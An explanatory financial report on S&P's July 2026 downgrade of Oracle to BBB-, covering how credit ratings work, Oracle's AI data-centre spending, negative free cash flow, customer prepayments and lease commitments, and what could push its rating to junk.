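# Oracle's downgrade to BBB-: AI data-centre spending and the risk of a junk rating

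## The July 2026 downgrade and how credit ratings work

On 9 July 2026 S&P Global Ratings lowered the long-term credit rating of Oracle, the American software and cloud computing company, from BBB to BBB-. A credit rating is an agency's opinion, given as a letter grade, of how likely a borrower is to repay its debt in full and on time. BBB- is the lowest investment-grade rating, and anything below it is called speculative grade, high yield or, more commonly, junk. PPC Land, a news site for the marketing trade, reported that S&P also cut Oracle's short-term rating from A-2 to A-3 and gave both ratings a stable outlook. The local news service Milwaukee NNS quoted the analysts' reason: "Oracle Corp.'s rapidly expanding AI infrastructure business is increasing its overall credit risk".

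For most of its history, Oracle sold databases, which companies and governments use to keep their records. It also sold software for tasks such as accounting and payroll. Customers pay for these products every year and seldom switch to others, so the business brings in steady cash. It also needs few expensive assets. Oracle's newer business is cloud infrastructure. It fills data centres with AI chips and rents out the computing power, above all to OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Oracle also leases data centres from other owners for many years at a time.

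Oracle's accounts already show its shift towards cloud computing. For fiscal 2026, which ended on 31 May 2026, Oracle (2026) reported cloud revenue of $34.0 billion, up 39%, and software revenue of $24.5 billion, down 1%. Services and hardware brought the total to about $67 billion. The cloud figure includes both business applications that customers use over the internet and cloud infrastructure, the computing power Oracle rents out from data centres. S&P put cloud infrastructure alone at 27% of revenue in fiscal 2026 and, according to PPC Land, projected almost 60% by fiscal 2028.

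### The rating scales

S&P, Moody's and Fitch dominate the grading of corporate debt. Their grades rank borrowers against one another and do not state a chance of default. S&P considers an AA borrower less likely to default than a BBB borrower, but S&P Global Ratings' *Guide to Credit Rating Essentials* (2024) attaches no percentage to either grade and offers no guarantee. Fitch Ratings' *Rating Definitions* (2024) also states that its grades do not imply any specific probability of default. Moody's grades reflect both how likely a default is and how much lenders would lose in one, according to its *Rating Symbols and Definitions* (2023).

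S&P and Fitch rate borrowers from AAA, the safest, down to D, which means default. The Moody's scale runs from Aaa to C. S&P adds plus and minus signs to most of its letters, and Moody's adds the numbers 1, 2 and 3, with 1 the strongest. S&P's BBB category therefore has three steps, or notches (BBB+, BBB and BBB-), and the Moody's equivalents are Baa1, Baa2 and Baa3. The three agencies rated Oracle as follows in November 2026.

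| Agency | Lowest investment grade | Highest junk grade | Oracle's long-term rating | Outlook | Oracle's short-term rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S&P | BBB- | BB+ | BBB- | Stable (set in July 2026) | A-3 |
| Moody's | Baa3 | Ba1 | Baa2 | Negative | P-2 |
| Fitch | BBB- | BB+ | BBB | Stable | F2 |

Moody's rates Oracle Baa2 and Fitch rates it BBB, which are equivalent grades one notch above S&P's BBB-. Both agencies confirmed their ratings on 2 November 2026, when Oracle was preparing to sell new bonds and shares. The Chinese financial site Eastmoney reported Moody's decision in *穆迪确认甲骨文“Baa2”高级无担保债务评级 维持负面展望* (2026) and Fitch's in *惠誉确认甲骨文“BBB”发行人评级* (2026). S&P had not cut its rating further by 28 November, when Scott (2026), in *Credit Markets Brand Oracle And SpaceX As Junk Despite Investment-Grade Ratings*, still described Oracle's ratings as investment grade. A one-notch cut would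 have made S&P's rating junk.

S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines a BBB borrower as having "adequate capacity" to meet its commitments, but a bad economy or a change in circumstances is more likely to weaken that capacity than an A-rated borrower's. BB is the highest category with "significant speculative characteristics". A BB borrower can currently meet its commitments but faces large, continuing uncertainties that could leave it unable to. Moody's similarly describes Baa as moderate credit risk and Ba as substantial credit risk.

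Short-term ratings cover debts due within about a year, such as commercial paper, the short-dated notes that large companies sell to meet everyday cash needs. S&P calls an A-2 borrower's capacity to repay satisfactory and an A-3 borrower's adequate. The next grade down, B, is for borrowers it regards as vulnerable. Since July, Oracle has had the lowest investment-grade rating on both S&P's long-term and short-term scales.

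An outlook indicates where an agency thinks a rating may move. S&P looks up to two years ahead for investment-grade borrowers and up to one year for junk borrowers. "Stable" means that a change is unlikely, and "negative" means that the agency may lower the rating. Outlooks do not bind the agency, and S&P can change a rating even while its outlook is stable. S&P moved Oracle to a negative outlook in July 2025 and cut the rating twelve months later. Investing.com's *Moody’s revises Oracle’s outlook to negative amid AI expansion* (2025) reported that Moody's also moved to a negative outlook on 28 July 2025. More than fifteen months later, Moody's had neither cut the rating nor withdrawn the negative outlook. The grades alone can therefore mislead, because Moody's, which rates Oracle higher, says it may lower its rating, while S&P expects to leave its own unchanged.

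S&P charges the borrower for a rating, which creates a conflict of interest. As safeguards, its guide says, the staff who negotiate fees take no part in the analysis, and a committee votes on each rating. Because the borrower pays for the rating, analysts also get access to its managers and sometimes to non-public information. Fitch Ratings says that its forecasts may draw on management projections that it cannot disclose. An agency may therefore have good reasons for a rating that looks generous from outside, but outsiders cannot fully check them.

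### Why the line below BBB- matters

Oracle's downgrade from BBB to BBB- was one notch, and a further cut to BB+ would also be one notch. The second cut would not necessarily reflect a larger decline in Oracle's ability to pay, but it would have much larger consequences because of how investors use the ratings.

According to S&P Global Ratings, "investment grade" originally described bonds that bank regulators and market participants considered suitable for financial institutions to hold. Market participants now consider BBB- the lowest investment grade, according to S&P's guide. Pension funds, insurers, banks and mutual funds often write rating thresholds into their investment rules. A fund whose rules require investment grade can buy a BBB- bond but not a BB+ one, whatever its managers think of the borrower. When a company's rating falls below BBB-, it immediately loses some of its potential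 lenders. Index rules can also force some existing holders to sell its bonds, and the remaining lenders usually want more interest.

Investors call a company that drops from investment grade to junk a fallen angel, and people were using the phrase about Oracle within weeks of the downgrade. In *Oracle Corp goes for high-stakes ratings gamble in AI strategy*, a Reuters analysis of 4 August, Ranganathan (2026) quoted Lindsay Tyler, a credit analyst at Morgan Stanley, who thought a second agency might move Oracle to the bottom of the BBB category by the end of the year. She called a fall to junk a medium-term risk, not an immediate one. Moody's and Fitch confirmed their ratings in November, so no second agency had followed S&P by then.

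### The measures in the argument

The dispute over Oracle uses a handful of financial measures. In the examples below, Larkfield is an invented company that rents out computer servers.

- EBITDA is earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation. The last two are the yearly accounting charges for the ageing of long-lived assets, so EBITDA is a rough measure of operating profit before the cost of assets and debt. Larkfield takes in $1,000 million a year and spends $600 million on wages, electricity and other running costs, which leaves an EBITDA of $400 million.
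- Leverage is debt divided by EBITDA. Larkfield owes $1,600 million, so its leverage is 4, which analysts write as 4x.
- Free cash flow is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, the money a company spends on long-lived assets such as chips and servers. Larkfield's operations bring in $300 million after interest and tax, and it buys $500 million of servers, so its free cash flow is minus $200 million.
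- Contracted backlog is revenue that customers have contracted for and the company has not yet recognised in its accounts, where it appears as remaining performance obligations, or RPO. A customer that agrees to pay Larkfield $250 million a year for four years adds $1,000 million to the backlog on signing, and $750 million remains after the first year.
- A credit spread is the yield on a company's bond minus the yield on a government bond of the same maturity. If Larkfield's ten-year bond yields 6.5% and the government's yields 4.5%, the spread is 2 percentage points, or 200 basis points (a basis point is one hundredth of a percentage point).
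- A credit default swap, or CDS, is a contract that pays out if a borrower defaults. At a price of 150 basis points, a lender pays $150,000 a year to protect $10 million of Larkfield's debt.

Leverage needs the most care because each agency adjusts debt and EBITDA in its own way. Using Oracle's reported numbers, Ranganathan put its debt at $129.5 billion, or roughly 4.3 times EBITDA. S&P's own estimate for May 2026, cited in the same article, was 3.6 times. Both figures are valid, but one agency's leverage figure cannot be compared with another agency's limit. The choice of method matters less when comparing Oracle with its larger rivals, because Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all had ratios below 1.

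EBITDA also makes any company that must keep buying equipment look better than it is, because it leaves out depreciation as that equipment wears out. Free cash flow subtracts the purchases when the company pays for them. In fiscal 2026 Oracle's operations produced a record $32.0 billion in cash, but its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion, which implies capital expenditure of almost $56 billion. However, free cash flow makes any fast-growing builder look worse than it may turn out to be, because it subtracts the full price of a new data centre's equipment in the year of purchase, while the revenue arrives over several years.

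A backlog is revenue that customers have promised, so its value depends on whether they can pay. It does not measure profit, because the company still has to pay to provide the service.

### What the shares did in July

Oracle's shares rose 2.7% on Thursday 9 July, the day of the downgrade, according to Bolsamania's *S&P deja a Oracle a un solo escalón del bono basura* (2026). The Next Web's *Oracle is one notch above junk after S&P downgrade* mentions a fall of nearly 6% in the same paragraph as the downgrade, but dates the fall only to "Thursday". If Bolsamania is right, the fall came on a different Thursday and was not the shares' first response to the downgrade.

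The rise in the share price is weak evidence that shareholders were unconcerned. Many of them probably expected the cut, because S&P had warned of it a year earlier with a negative outlook, and a share price moves for many reasons in a single day. Ranganathan wrote that by 4 August the price had halved since June, to $129. The fall followed Oracle's June results, which showed the negative free cash flow and about $260 billion of signed data-centre leases.

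Share prices are an indirect guide to credit. If Oracle's spending on AI pays off, shareholders keep the gains, while bondholders receive only their interest and their money back. Brad Briner, North Carolina's state treasurer, chairs the authority that invests the retirement funds of the state's public employees. He described the lender's position to Reuters: "We get the downside risks but don't get as much upside."

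### The question that divides the parties

Few people dispute that Oracle's finances are strained. David Brown, a portfolio manager at Neuberger, an investment firm that holds Oracle's bonds, told Reuters that Oracle had "the most strained balance sheet within the sector". He remained confident in the company because he believed it was committed to investment-grade ratings and would manage its debt to keep them. Oracle has said the same on its earnings calls.

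Others think the commitment cannot make up for the figures. In a Fortune commentary on 18 September, *S&P kept Oracle investment grade. Its own numbers don't support that call*, Koharki (2026) accepted that agencies may give a company time to prove its business model but insisted that "the numbers must also make sense". Many bond investors had reached a similar view by the summer and were demanding yields more typical of junk bonds.

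Much of the disagreement over Oracle's credit is about its future cash flow. S&P and Fitch both expect free cash flow to turn positive by fiscal 2029, once the new data centres are running and the backlog has begun to produce revenue. People who accept that forecast see a sound company in a period of heavy spending, while those who doubt that the customers will pay, or that the data centres will earn enough to cover their costs, see a junk-quality borrower despite the investment-grade rating.

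## How AI data centres use up Oracle's cash

Oracle pays most of the costs of an AI contract before it collects most of the revenue, so even a profitable contract uses up cash at first. Oracle has signed contracts worth several hundred billion dollars since mid-2025.

### One contract from start to finish

Customers sign contracts to rent computing power from Oracle, typically for up to five years in the AI deals that Ranganathan described. Oracle adds the promised sum to its contracted backlog, even if the customer has paid nothing yet. The backlog rose from $138 billion in May 2025 to $638 billion in May 2026. Oracle expected to turn about 12% of the $638 billion into revenue within a year, 34% in the following two years, another 34% in the two years after that, and the rest later.

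Oracle then needs a data centre, which it generally leases for 15 to 19 years. The lease may begin long after Oracle signs it. Leasing spares Oracle the cost of construction, but David Gonzales, an analyst at Moody's, told Reuters that Oracle cannot sell a rented data centre or pledge it as security for a loan.

Oracle then buys servers and GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing. Their full price reduces free cash flow at once but reduces profit only gradually, through depreciation. This is the main reason Oracle could report a net profit of $17.1 billion in fiscal 2026 despite negative free cash flow.

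Oracle then installs and connects the equipment. Rent and electricity bills can start before the customer uses the site. Oracle starts recognising revenue when it makes the service available, and spreads subscription revenue evenly over the contract. In its September results, Oracle (2026) reported that it had delivered 850 megawatts of new capacity and more than 300,000 GPUs since the end of May. Cloud infrastructure revenue for the quarter was $7.4 billion, up 121% on a year earlier.

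When a customer's five-year contract expires, Oracle can still have ten or more years of rent to pay on the data centre. *Oracle, Adding It Up*, from the financial newsletter capefearadvisors, quotes Oracle's warning that its lease terms "typically do not align with the duration and pricing of customer contracts". Once a contract expires, Oracle has to persuade the customer to renew or find a new one, and it may need to buy new chips. So far it has renewed or resold capacity easily. AlphaSense's *Oracle Corp Earnings*, a summary of the September results, put the use of Oracle's GPUs at 97.9% and reported that Oracle was renewing or reselling capacity at prices 20% higher than before. However, AI computing was scarce when Oracle got those prices, and most of its large contracts will expire in the 2030s.

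### Why faster growth makes cash flow worse at first

Larkfield, the invented server company from the previous section, can show the effect of growth. Suppose each new contract requires $600 million of equipment in the first year. In each of the next five years, the customer pays $250 million, and rent, power and other running costs take $80 million, leaving $170 million. Over the six years, the contract brings in $850 million after running costs, $250 million more than the equipment cost.

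The table shows free cash flow, in millions of dollars before interest and tax, for three versions of Larkfield. The first signs a single contract. The second signs one every year. The third signs one, two, four and then eight contracts in its first four years, and none after that.

| Year | A single contract | One new contract a year | Doubling for four years, then none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -600 | -600 | -600 |
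| 2 | +170 | -430 | -1,030 |
| 3 | +170 | -260 | -1,890 |
| 4 | +170 | -90 | -3,610 |
| 5 | +170 | +80 | +2,550 |
| 6 | +170 | +250 | +2,550 |

Every contract in the table is equally profitable, yet the fastest-growing Larkfield has by far the worst cash flow for four years. Its cash flow recovers as soon as it stops buying equipment, because 15 contracts are then bringing in money and there are no new ones to pay for.

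In the early years, bad contracts produce much the same cash flow as good ones. If each contract left only $100 million a year after running costs, instead of $170 million, it would lose $100 million over its life. In the doubling scenario, Larkfield's free cash flow in the fourth year would then be minus $4,100 million instead of minus $3,610 million. An outsider who saw only these figures would struggle to tell the sound business from the failing one, and Oracle's critics and defenders are in a similar position.

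Oracle reports cloud and software as one business, so its profit from renting out AI chips can't be separated from its profit on databases. Capefearadvisors calculated that the combined business's direct costs rose 56% in fiscal 2026 while its revenue rose 19%, and its margin fell from 63% to 59%. Costs normally rise when new sites are starting up, but they would also rise if the contracts were poor, and Oracle's published figures aren't detailed enough to show which explanation is right.

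### Oracle's cash flow since fiscal 2024

Oracle's accounts show how quickly its position changed. The figures below are in billions of dollars.

| Period | Revenue | Operating cash flow | Capital expenditure | Free cash flow | Debt at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2024 | 53.0 | 18.7 | 6.9 | +11.8 | about 87 |
| Fiscal 2025 | 57.4 | 20.8 | 21.2 | -0.4 | 92.6 |
| Fiscal 2026 | 67.4 | 32.0 | 55.7 | -23.7 | 129.5 |
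| Quarter to 31 August 2026 | 19.3 | 23.1 | 28.5 | -5.4 | 125.3 |

The debt figure for fiscal 2024 is an estimate, worked back from the May 2025 total and the borrowing and repayments in between.

In fiscal 2024 Oracle spent 13 cents of capital expenditure, or spending on long-lived assets, for every dollar of revenue. It spent 37 cents per dollar in fiscal 2025, 83 cents in fiscal 2026 and $1.47 in the quarter that ended in August 2026. Between fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2026, operating cash flow grew by more than two thirds, but capital expenditure rose eightfold.

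Oracle's free cash flow for the four quarters to 31 August 2026 adds up to minus $28.7 billion. The quarter to February was the worst, at minus $11.5 billion. The August quarter was better than that but worse than the same quarter of 2025, when free cash flow was minus $0.4 billion.

Oracle's debt fell by about $4 billion in the August quarter, although the company was still spending more than it earned. It had sold $20 billion of new shares, which covered the shortfall and some debt repayments. Interest is also using more of Oracle's cash. The expense was $1.4 billion in the quarter, up 55% from a year earlier.

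As of early December 2026, Oracle had not reported its results for the quarter ending 30 November. It published the previous year's results for the same quarter on 10 December 2025.

### How the spending plans grew

During fiscal 2026, Oracle raised its forecast of capital expenditure for the year from $35 billion to $50 billion, TechRadar reported. It ended up spending $55.7 billion, 11% more than the raised forecast.

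Oracle told investors to expect a net outlay of roughly $70 billion in fiscal 2027, plus $20 billion to $25 billion of equipment that customers would pay for in advance. Headlines could therefore give either $70 billion or $90 billion to $95 billion, depending on whether they included the customers' money. The larger figure is the like-for-like comparison with fiscal 2026's $55.7 billion. It also roughly equals Oracle's expected revenue for the year of at least $90 billion.

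The August quarter accounted for about 30% of that spending. To keep to its guidance, Oracle will have to cut capital expenditure to between $20 billion and $22 billion a quarter for the rest of the fiscal year. Spending exceeded guidance in fiscal 2026, so another overrun would not be surprising.

### What the "$250 billion" refers to

The Next Web wrote in July that a "$250 billion data-centre expansion plan" was burning through Oracle's cash, but gave no source for the figure. The figure almost certainly comes from Oracle's lease commitments. TechRadar quoted Oracle's disclosure that it had $248 billion of additional lease commitments on 30 November 2025, nearly all for data centres and cloud capacity. *Oracle Lease Commits*, a note from the credit research firm CreditSights, put the total at $100 billion one quarter earlier. In February, Fortune (2026) rounded the $248 billion to "nearly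 $250 billion" and correctly described it as long-term leasing commitments.

Oracle's capital expenditure cannot explain the number, because its fiscal 2026 spending and the most it planned to spend in fiscal 2027 total only about $151 billion.

By May 2026 Oracle's lease commitments had reached about $260 billion. According to PPC Land, S&P expected these leases to begin between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2029 and counted another $13 billion of purchase commitments, mainly for power. The lease commitments rose by only $12 billion in six months, but Oracle may have signed far more than that, because a lease leaves this total when it begins and moves onto the balance sheet. Leased assets on the balance sheet more than doubled during fiscal 2026, from $13.1 billion to $29.7 billion.

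The Next Web's wording is therefore misleading. Oracle had paid none of the $260 billion in rent by May 2026, so the rent could not have caused the negative free cash flow of fiscal 2026, which came from buying equipment. If Oracle paid it evenly over 15 to 19 years, the rent would be about $14 billion to $17 billion a year, or around half of its operating cash flow in fiscal 2026. S&P already counts these commitments when it calculates Oracle's debt.

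In another respect the headline figure is too small, because a lease covers only the building or the capacity Oracle rents. Oracle still has to fill its data centres with chips, so the full cost of the expansion is the rent plus the capital expenditure.

### Customers who pay for the chips

Oracle has reduced the amount it must raise by having customers fund some of the hardware. In its results for the quarter to February 2026, Oracle said that in most of its new AI contracts, the customer either pays in advance so that Oracle can buy the GPUs, or buys the GPUs and supplies them to Oracle. In June, Oracle (2026) put the prepaid and customer-supplied hardware in its large AI contracts at $75 billion in total.

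The two arrangements have a similar purpose but affect the accounts differently. If a customer prepays $1 billion and Oracle spends it on chips, operating cash flow and capital expenditure both rise by $1 billion, and free cash flow does not change. If the customer buys the chips itself, Oracle neither receives nor spends the money. Oracle's capital expenditure therefore depends partly on which arrangement its customers choose.

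Oracle did not say how much of the $75 billion took each form, and most of it had not arrived as cash. Oracle received $4.6 billion of long-dated prepayments in the quarter to May 2026 and $11.4 billion in the quarter to August, a total of $16 billion. It had received none in fiscal 2024 or fiscal 2025.

### Whether a prepayment is closer to a sale or a loan

Customers have always paid Oracle in advance for some things, such as a year of software support, but the new prepayments arrive much further ahead of the service. In its accounts, Oracle calls them "customer prepayments with significant financing component", meaning that the customer is in effect lending Oracle money as well as buying a service. Oracle records the cash as deferred revenue, a liability that it reduces as it provides the computing power. It also records interest on the money at close to its own borrowing rate. But it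 includes the whole prepayment in operating cash flow, which would not include a bank loan.

The objection is that this makes the business appear to generate more cash than it does. capefearadvisors emphasised that the accounting itself treats the payments partly as borrowing. The newsletter also noticed that Oracle introduced a new measure, "net cash outlay for capital expenditures", in the same results that showed free cash flow of minus $23.7 billion. The measure subtracts customer prepayments and some short-term equipment financing from capital expenditure, which reduces the fiscal 2026 figure from $55.7 billion to $47.7 billion. The newsletter did not accuse Oracle of breaking any rule. Oracle defines the measure and shows the calculation, and its auditor approved the annual accounts.

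A prepayment is much like a loan. Suppose Larkfield's customer pays $600 million of the $1,250 million contract in the first year, which covers the equipment. The customer then owes $130 million a year, and Larkfield keeps $50 million of that after running costs. If Larkfield instead borrows the $600 million and repays $120 million a year, it also keeps $50 million. Leaving interest aside, Larkfield has the same amount of cash in every year, but its reported free cash flow in the first year is zero with the prepayment and minus $600 million with the loan.

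If the customer goes bankrupt after two years of service, Larkfield still owes its lender $360 million if it borrowed, but if it took the prepayment, it has already been paid for its equipment and owes no lender anything. That protection is valuable for a company whose largest customers are young and unprofitable, and it is a good reason not to treat prepayments as ordinary debt. However, Larkfield must keep paying for rent and power while it works off the prepayment, and it might have to return some of the money if it fails to provide the service.

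The treatment makes a large difference to Oracle's recent results:

| | As Oracle reports it | Without long-dated prepayments |
|---|---|---|
| Operating cash flow, quarter to August 2026 | $23.1 billion | $11.7 billion |
| Growth on a year earlier | 184% | 44% |
| Free cash flow, quarter to August 2026 | -$5.4 billion | -$16.8 billion |
| Free cash flow, 12 months to August 2026 | -$28.7 billion | -$44.7 billion |

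Oracle's version is the better guide to how much money it has to raise from investors, since customers have paid for those chips. The version without prepayments better reflects how much cash the business produces from services it already provides. The record operating cash flow in the August quarter came much more from customers paying early than from growth in that underlying business.

Oracle's new measure, net outlay, deducts prepayments from spending, but reported operating cash flow also includes them as cash coming in. Subtracting the August quarter's net outlay of $18.0 billion from the reported operating cash flow of $23.1 billion therefore counts the prepayments twice, and the resulting surplus of $5.1 billion is overstated.

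The prepayments may also make the August quarter a poor guide to the rest of the fiscal year. Oracle expected to receive $20 billion to $25 billion in prepayments in fiscal 2027, and about half arrived in the first three months. Unless customers prepay more than Oracle forecast, the remaining three quarters will bring in a combined $9 billion to $14 billion in prepayments.

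## S&P's view: still investment grade, by one notch

S&P's rating depends mainly on what it expects of Oracle in fiscal 2029. Its analysts said in July 2026 that Oracle's credit measures at the time were not investment grade. They left the rating at BBB- because they expect the new data centres to produce cash within about three years, and because they believe Oracle will sell shares if necessary to avoid a junk rating.

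### How S&P's forecasts fell behind

S&P had rated Oracle BBB since 2022, when it lowered the rating from BBB+ over the purchase of Cerner, a medical-records company. When it added a negative outlook in July 2025, it expected Oracle's cash flow to roughly break even after spending on AI. Investing.com's *Oracle faces negative outlook at S&P as cloud growth strains cash flow* (2025) reports that S&P forecast capital expenditure of nearly $27 billion for fiscal 2026 and free operating cash flow, its version of free cash flow, of about $1 billion. Oracle spent more than twice S&P's forecast and ran a large cash deficit.

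The forecasts for fiscal 2027 also soon needed correcting. PPC Land's *S&P cuts Oracle to BBB- as AI buildout widens cash deficit* (2026), a detailed account of the downgrade report, gives the old and new figures, which appear below with the July 2025 forecasts.

| Measure | S&P's earlier forecast | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure, fiscal 2026 | Nearly $27 billion | $55.7 billion (actual) |
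| Free cash flow, fiscal 2026 | About $1 billion | -$23.7 billion (actual, Oracle's measure) |
| Capital expenditure, fiscal 2027 | $60 billion | $90 billion to $95 billion (Oracle's guidance) |
| Free cash flow, fiscal 2027 | -$24 billion | Nearly -$42 billion (S&P, July 2026) |
| Leverage, fiscal 2027 | 4.8 | Around 4.5 (S&P, July 2026) |

In the July 2026 report, S&P admitted that it had "underestimated the scale of the investments required to expand the AI business". It held a call for investors on 13 July to explain the downgrade, and listed Andrew Chang, a director in its technology team, as the speaker. According to Koharki, S&P said it was "playing catch up" with Oracle's spending plans.

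S&P attributed most of the increase in fiscal 2027 spending to higher component prices and new contracts. The higher prices are worse for Oracle's credit, because they raise the cost of capacity that Oracle may already have promised at a fixed price. If it has, they permanently reduce its profit.

The forecast cash deficit grew by $18 billion, much less than the $30 billion to $35 billion increase in spending, because customers are paying for some of the equipment. The $42 billion deficit already accounts for their prepayments. If those total the $20 billion to $25 billion Oracle expects, the deficit without them would be more than $60 billion.

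S&P's cash forecast for fiscal 2027 looks fairly cautious. Oracle expects a net outlay of about $70 billion after prepayments, so S&P's forecast deficit of $42 billion implies that Oracle's operations will bring in about $28 billion, excluding those prepayments. That is almost the same as in fiscal 2026, although Oracle expects its revenue to rise by a third. Oracle's free cash flow was minus $5.4 billion in the first quarter. To reach S&P's figure, its deficits would have to average about $12 billion over the next three quarters, more than in its worst quarter so far. The comparison is rough because S&P adjusts cash flow in its own way and large prepayments helped the first quarter.

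### Why S&P considers the business riskier

S&P expects cloud infrastructure to provide almost 60% of Oracle's revenue by fiscal 2028, up from 27% in fiscal 2026. If the rest of Oracle did not grow, that share would require cloud infrastructure revenue of about $74 billion, four times the fiscal 2026 level. Such growth is plausible because Oracle expects to recognise about $217 billion of contracted revenue, or 34% of its May 2026 backlog, over fiscal 2028 and 2029 together.

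This growth would make Oracle larger but less predictable. Customers who rent GPUs can switch suppliers more easily than Oracle's software customers can. Koharki reported that S&P called the new business a "no moat business", meaning little protects it from competitors.

S&P also described the path to profit as uncertain and the business's unit economics (the revenue and costs of each contract or site) as opaque. Any information Oracle shared privately evidently did not resolve this, so S&P is forecasting positive cash flow without a clear view of the business's profitability.

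Competition is also increasing. SpaceX has begun leasing computing capacity to Anthropic and Alphabet, and S&P thought Meta might do the same. PPC Land noted that the Anthropic agreement was a 180-day lease that either side could cancel with 90 days' notice. Oracle's large AI contracts run for several years, which gives it more security, but short leases from rivals could affect the price it gets when those contracts end. S&P expects Oracle to suffer more in a downturn than the other hyperscalers, which have stronger finances and can use spare capacity for their own services.

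S&P did not dispute that demand was strong in July 2026. Oracle's backlog had kept growing even after the company began requiring prepayments, which few customers would accept if they could easily find capacity elsewhere. But S&P warned that demand could fall if AI developers could no longer raise money or stopped subsidising their customers, or if businesses gained less from AI than they had hoped. Much of the effect on Oracle would come when contracts were due for renewal. Chang told Reuters that the mismatch between Oracle's long leases and its shorter customer contracts was an "absolutely key risk". Ranganathan reported Chang as saying that lenders have to assume that in several years "the AI demand is the same or hopefully better than today".

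OpenAI accounted for about half of the $638 billion backlog at the time of the downgrade, or roughly $320 billion. *S&P Global sees OpenAI as a "key credit risk" for Oracle* (2026), from the AI news site The Decoder, quotes S&P's description of OpenAI in its title. If OpenAI could not pay, Oracle might have to keep paying rent on data centres whose leases it could not end or which it could fill only at lower prices. S&P said it was following OpenAI's commitments to data-centre operators and chip makers as a guide to its prospects. Those commitments show how much computing OpenAI expects to need, but they also add to its bills, so they are an ambiguous measure of its credit.

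### What would change the rating

Oracle lost its BBB rating because S&P expected leverage of around 4.5 in fiscal 2027, above the limit of 4 that it had set for that grade. S&P could now lower the rating to junk for any one of these reasons:

- It expects Oracle to sustain leverage above 4.5.
- It stops believing that Oracle is on a path to positive free operating cash flow by fiscal 2029.
- It takes a negative view of Oracle's AI strategy or of the AI industry as a whole.

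The last condition lets S&P act even if Oracle's figures meet its forecasts. A serious setback at OpenAI, for example, could change S&P's view of Oracle's strategy long before OpenAI missed a payment.

Oracle could return to BBB if it met its growth targets, consistently produced positive cash flow and brought leverage down towards 3.5 for a sustained period. S&P called an upgrade unlikely over the next two years, which is consistent with its forecast of large deficits for most of that time.

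Chang estimated that leverage was 3.6 in May 2026 and projected a peak of 4.4 within the following two fiscal years. Leverage would reach the limit of 4.5 if Oracle's debt turned out just over 2% higher than he projected, or its EBITDA just over 2% lower. On an EBITDA of $40 billion, the 0.1 difference is $4 billion of debt, and Oracle exceeded its own spending forecast for fiscal 2026 by more than that.

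The word "sustain" gives Oracle some leeway. S&P might overlook a brief rise above 4.5 if it expected new data centres to bring the ratio back down soon. It has not said publicly how long it would wait.

The ratio also depends on how S&P counts leases. According to PPC Land, S&P added the $260 billion of lease commitments to Oracle's debt. Chang's ratio of 3.6 cannot include that full amount, because $260 billion alone is more than eight times Oracle's fiscal 2026 EBITDA of about $30 billion.

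### The date of the cash-flow test

Published accounts disagree about when Oracle has to produce positive cash flow. Koharki gave the deadline as 2028 and wrote that S&P expected positive cash flow that year. PPC Land gave it as fiscal 2029 and reported that S&P expected the deficit to peak in fiscal 2027 and cash flow to turn positive by 2029.

S&P's forecast for fiscal 2028, the year in between, supports the later date. *Oracle downgraded to BBB- by S&P*, from the bond-trading platform BondbloX, reported that S&P expected the deficit to narrow to about $25 billion that year. S&P would be unlikely to have given Oracle a stable outlook if it expected the company to fail its cash-flow test by that much. Oracle's fiscal 2029 begins in June 2028, which may explain the earlier date.

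S&P's condition also covers Oracle's progress toward positive cash flow, so S&P could cut the rating before May 2029 if results in 2027 or early 2028 made the target look unrealistic.

Oracle could miss the target because it had won more business, as in the Larkfield example, unless the new customers paid for their equipment in advance. It could improve its cash flow by signing fewer contracts and buying less equipment, but that would help only if the data centres already running earned more than they cost in rent, power and interest.

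### Whether S&P relaxed its limits

Rod Dubitsky, who writes a financial newsletter and thinks Oracle deserves a rating deep in junk, has accused S&P of leniency. He wrote in *AI Patient Zero* (2026) that S&P had acknowledged loosening its downgrade trigger, a change he had first criticised in December 2025.

S&P's past limits for Oracle support him. In *Oracle Corp. Rating Lowered To 'BBB'* (2022), S&P Global Ratings warned that it might cut Oracle to BBB- if the company did not keep its leverage, net of cash, below about 3.5x. The limit was still 3.5x when S&P gave Oracle a negative outlook in July 2025, but S&P had raised it to 4x by the time of the downgrade a year later.

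| Date | Oracle's rating | Leverage that could lead to a cut |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | BBB | About 3.5 |
| July 2025 | BBB | 3.5 |
| July 2026, before the downgrade | BBB | 4 |
| July 2026, after the downgrade | BBB- | 4.5 |

The change is awkward for S&P because Oracle's business was becoming riskier at the time. Lenders can usually accept more debt from a company with steady revenue than from one with uncertain revenue, so the new business gave S&P a reason to lower its limit. There is some case for raising it, because leverage compares debt that Oracle takes on now with earnings that its new data centres have barely begun to produce. A strict limit would also penalise almost any company during a large construction programme.

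Raising the limit probably delayed the downgrade but did not prevent it. Oracle's leverage was 3.3 in July 2025, and Chang's estimate for May 2026 was only slightly above the old limit. S&P's earlier forecast of 4.8 for fiscal 2027 exceeded both the old and new limits.

S&P relaxed the limit for BBB, which does not directly show that it has made it easier for Oracle to avoid junk. The limit of 4.5 applies to BBB-, a rating Oracle did not have before July 2026. But S&P now sets the two limits half a point apart. If it had kept the BBB limit at 3.5 with the same gap, the BBB- limit would be 4, well below Chang's projected peak. S&P also requires leverage of around 3.5 for an upgrade, which is close to its old standard for BBB.

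### Why S&P stopped at BBB-

On the July call, S&P described Oracle and SpaceX as "both no doubt outliers for investment-grade" and called Oracle a "show me" story with limited visibility. Koharki found these remarks hard to reconcile with the rating, and they do sound more like reasons for a further cut.

S&P expects Oracle to be "harvesting cash flow at years three, four, five of their contracts". A customer that began using a new data centre in fiscal 2027 would reach its third year in fiscal 2029, when S&P expects Oracle's cash flow to turn positive. Until then, S&P said, it was giving the company time to prove its case.

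This is a reasonable way to judge a company in the middle of a construction programme. A single year's deficit is a poor guide to whether Oracle will repay debts that run for many years, and its software business still brings in cash while the data centres grow. The weakness is in the forecasts. S&P's July 2025 forecast for fiscal 2026, made when that year had already begun, was too low by about half on capital expenditure and too high by almost $25 billion on cash flow. Its cash-flow forecast for fiscal 2029 extends much further ahead and covers a business that S&P calls opaque.

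Some of the past forecasting error came from underestimating how quickly Oracle would expand, which a lender can forgive. The forecast for fiscal 2029 also depends on how profitable the contracts are. There is still little evidence about that, because by July 2026 few of Oracle's large AI contracts had reached the years when S&P expects them to produce most of their cash.

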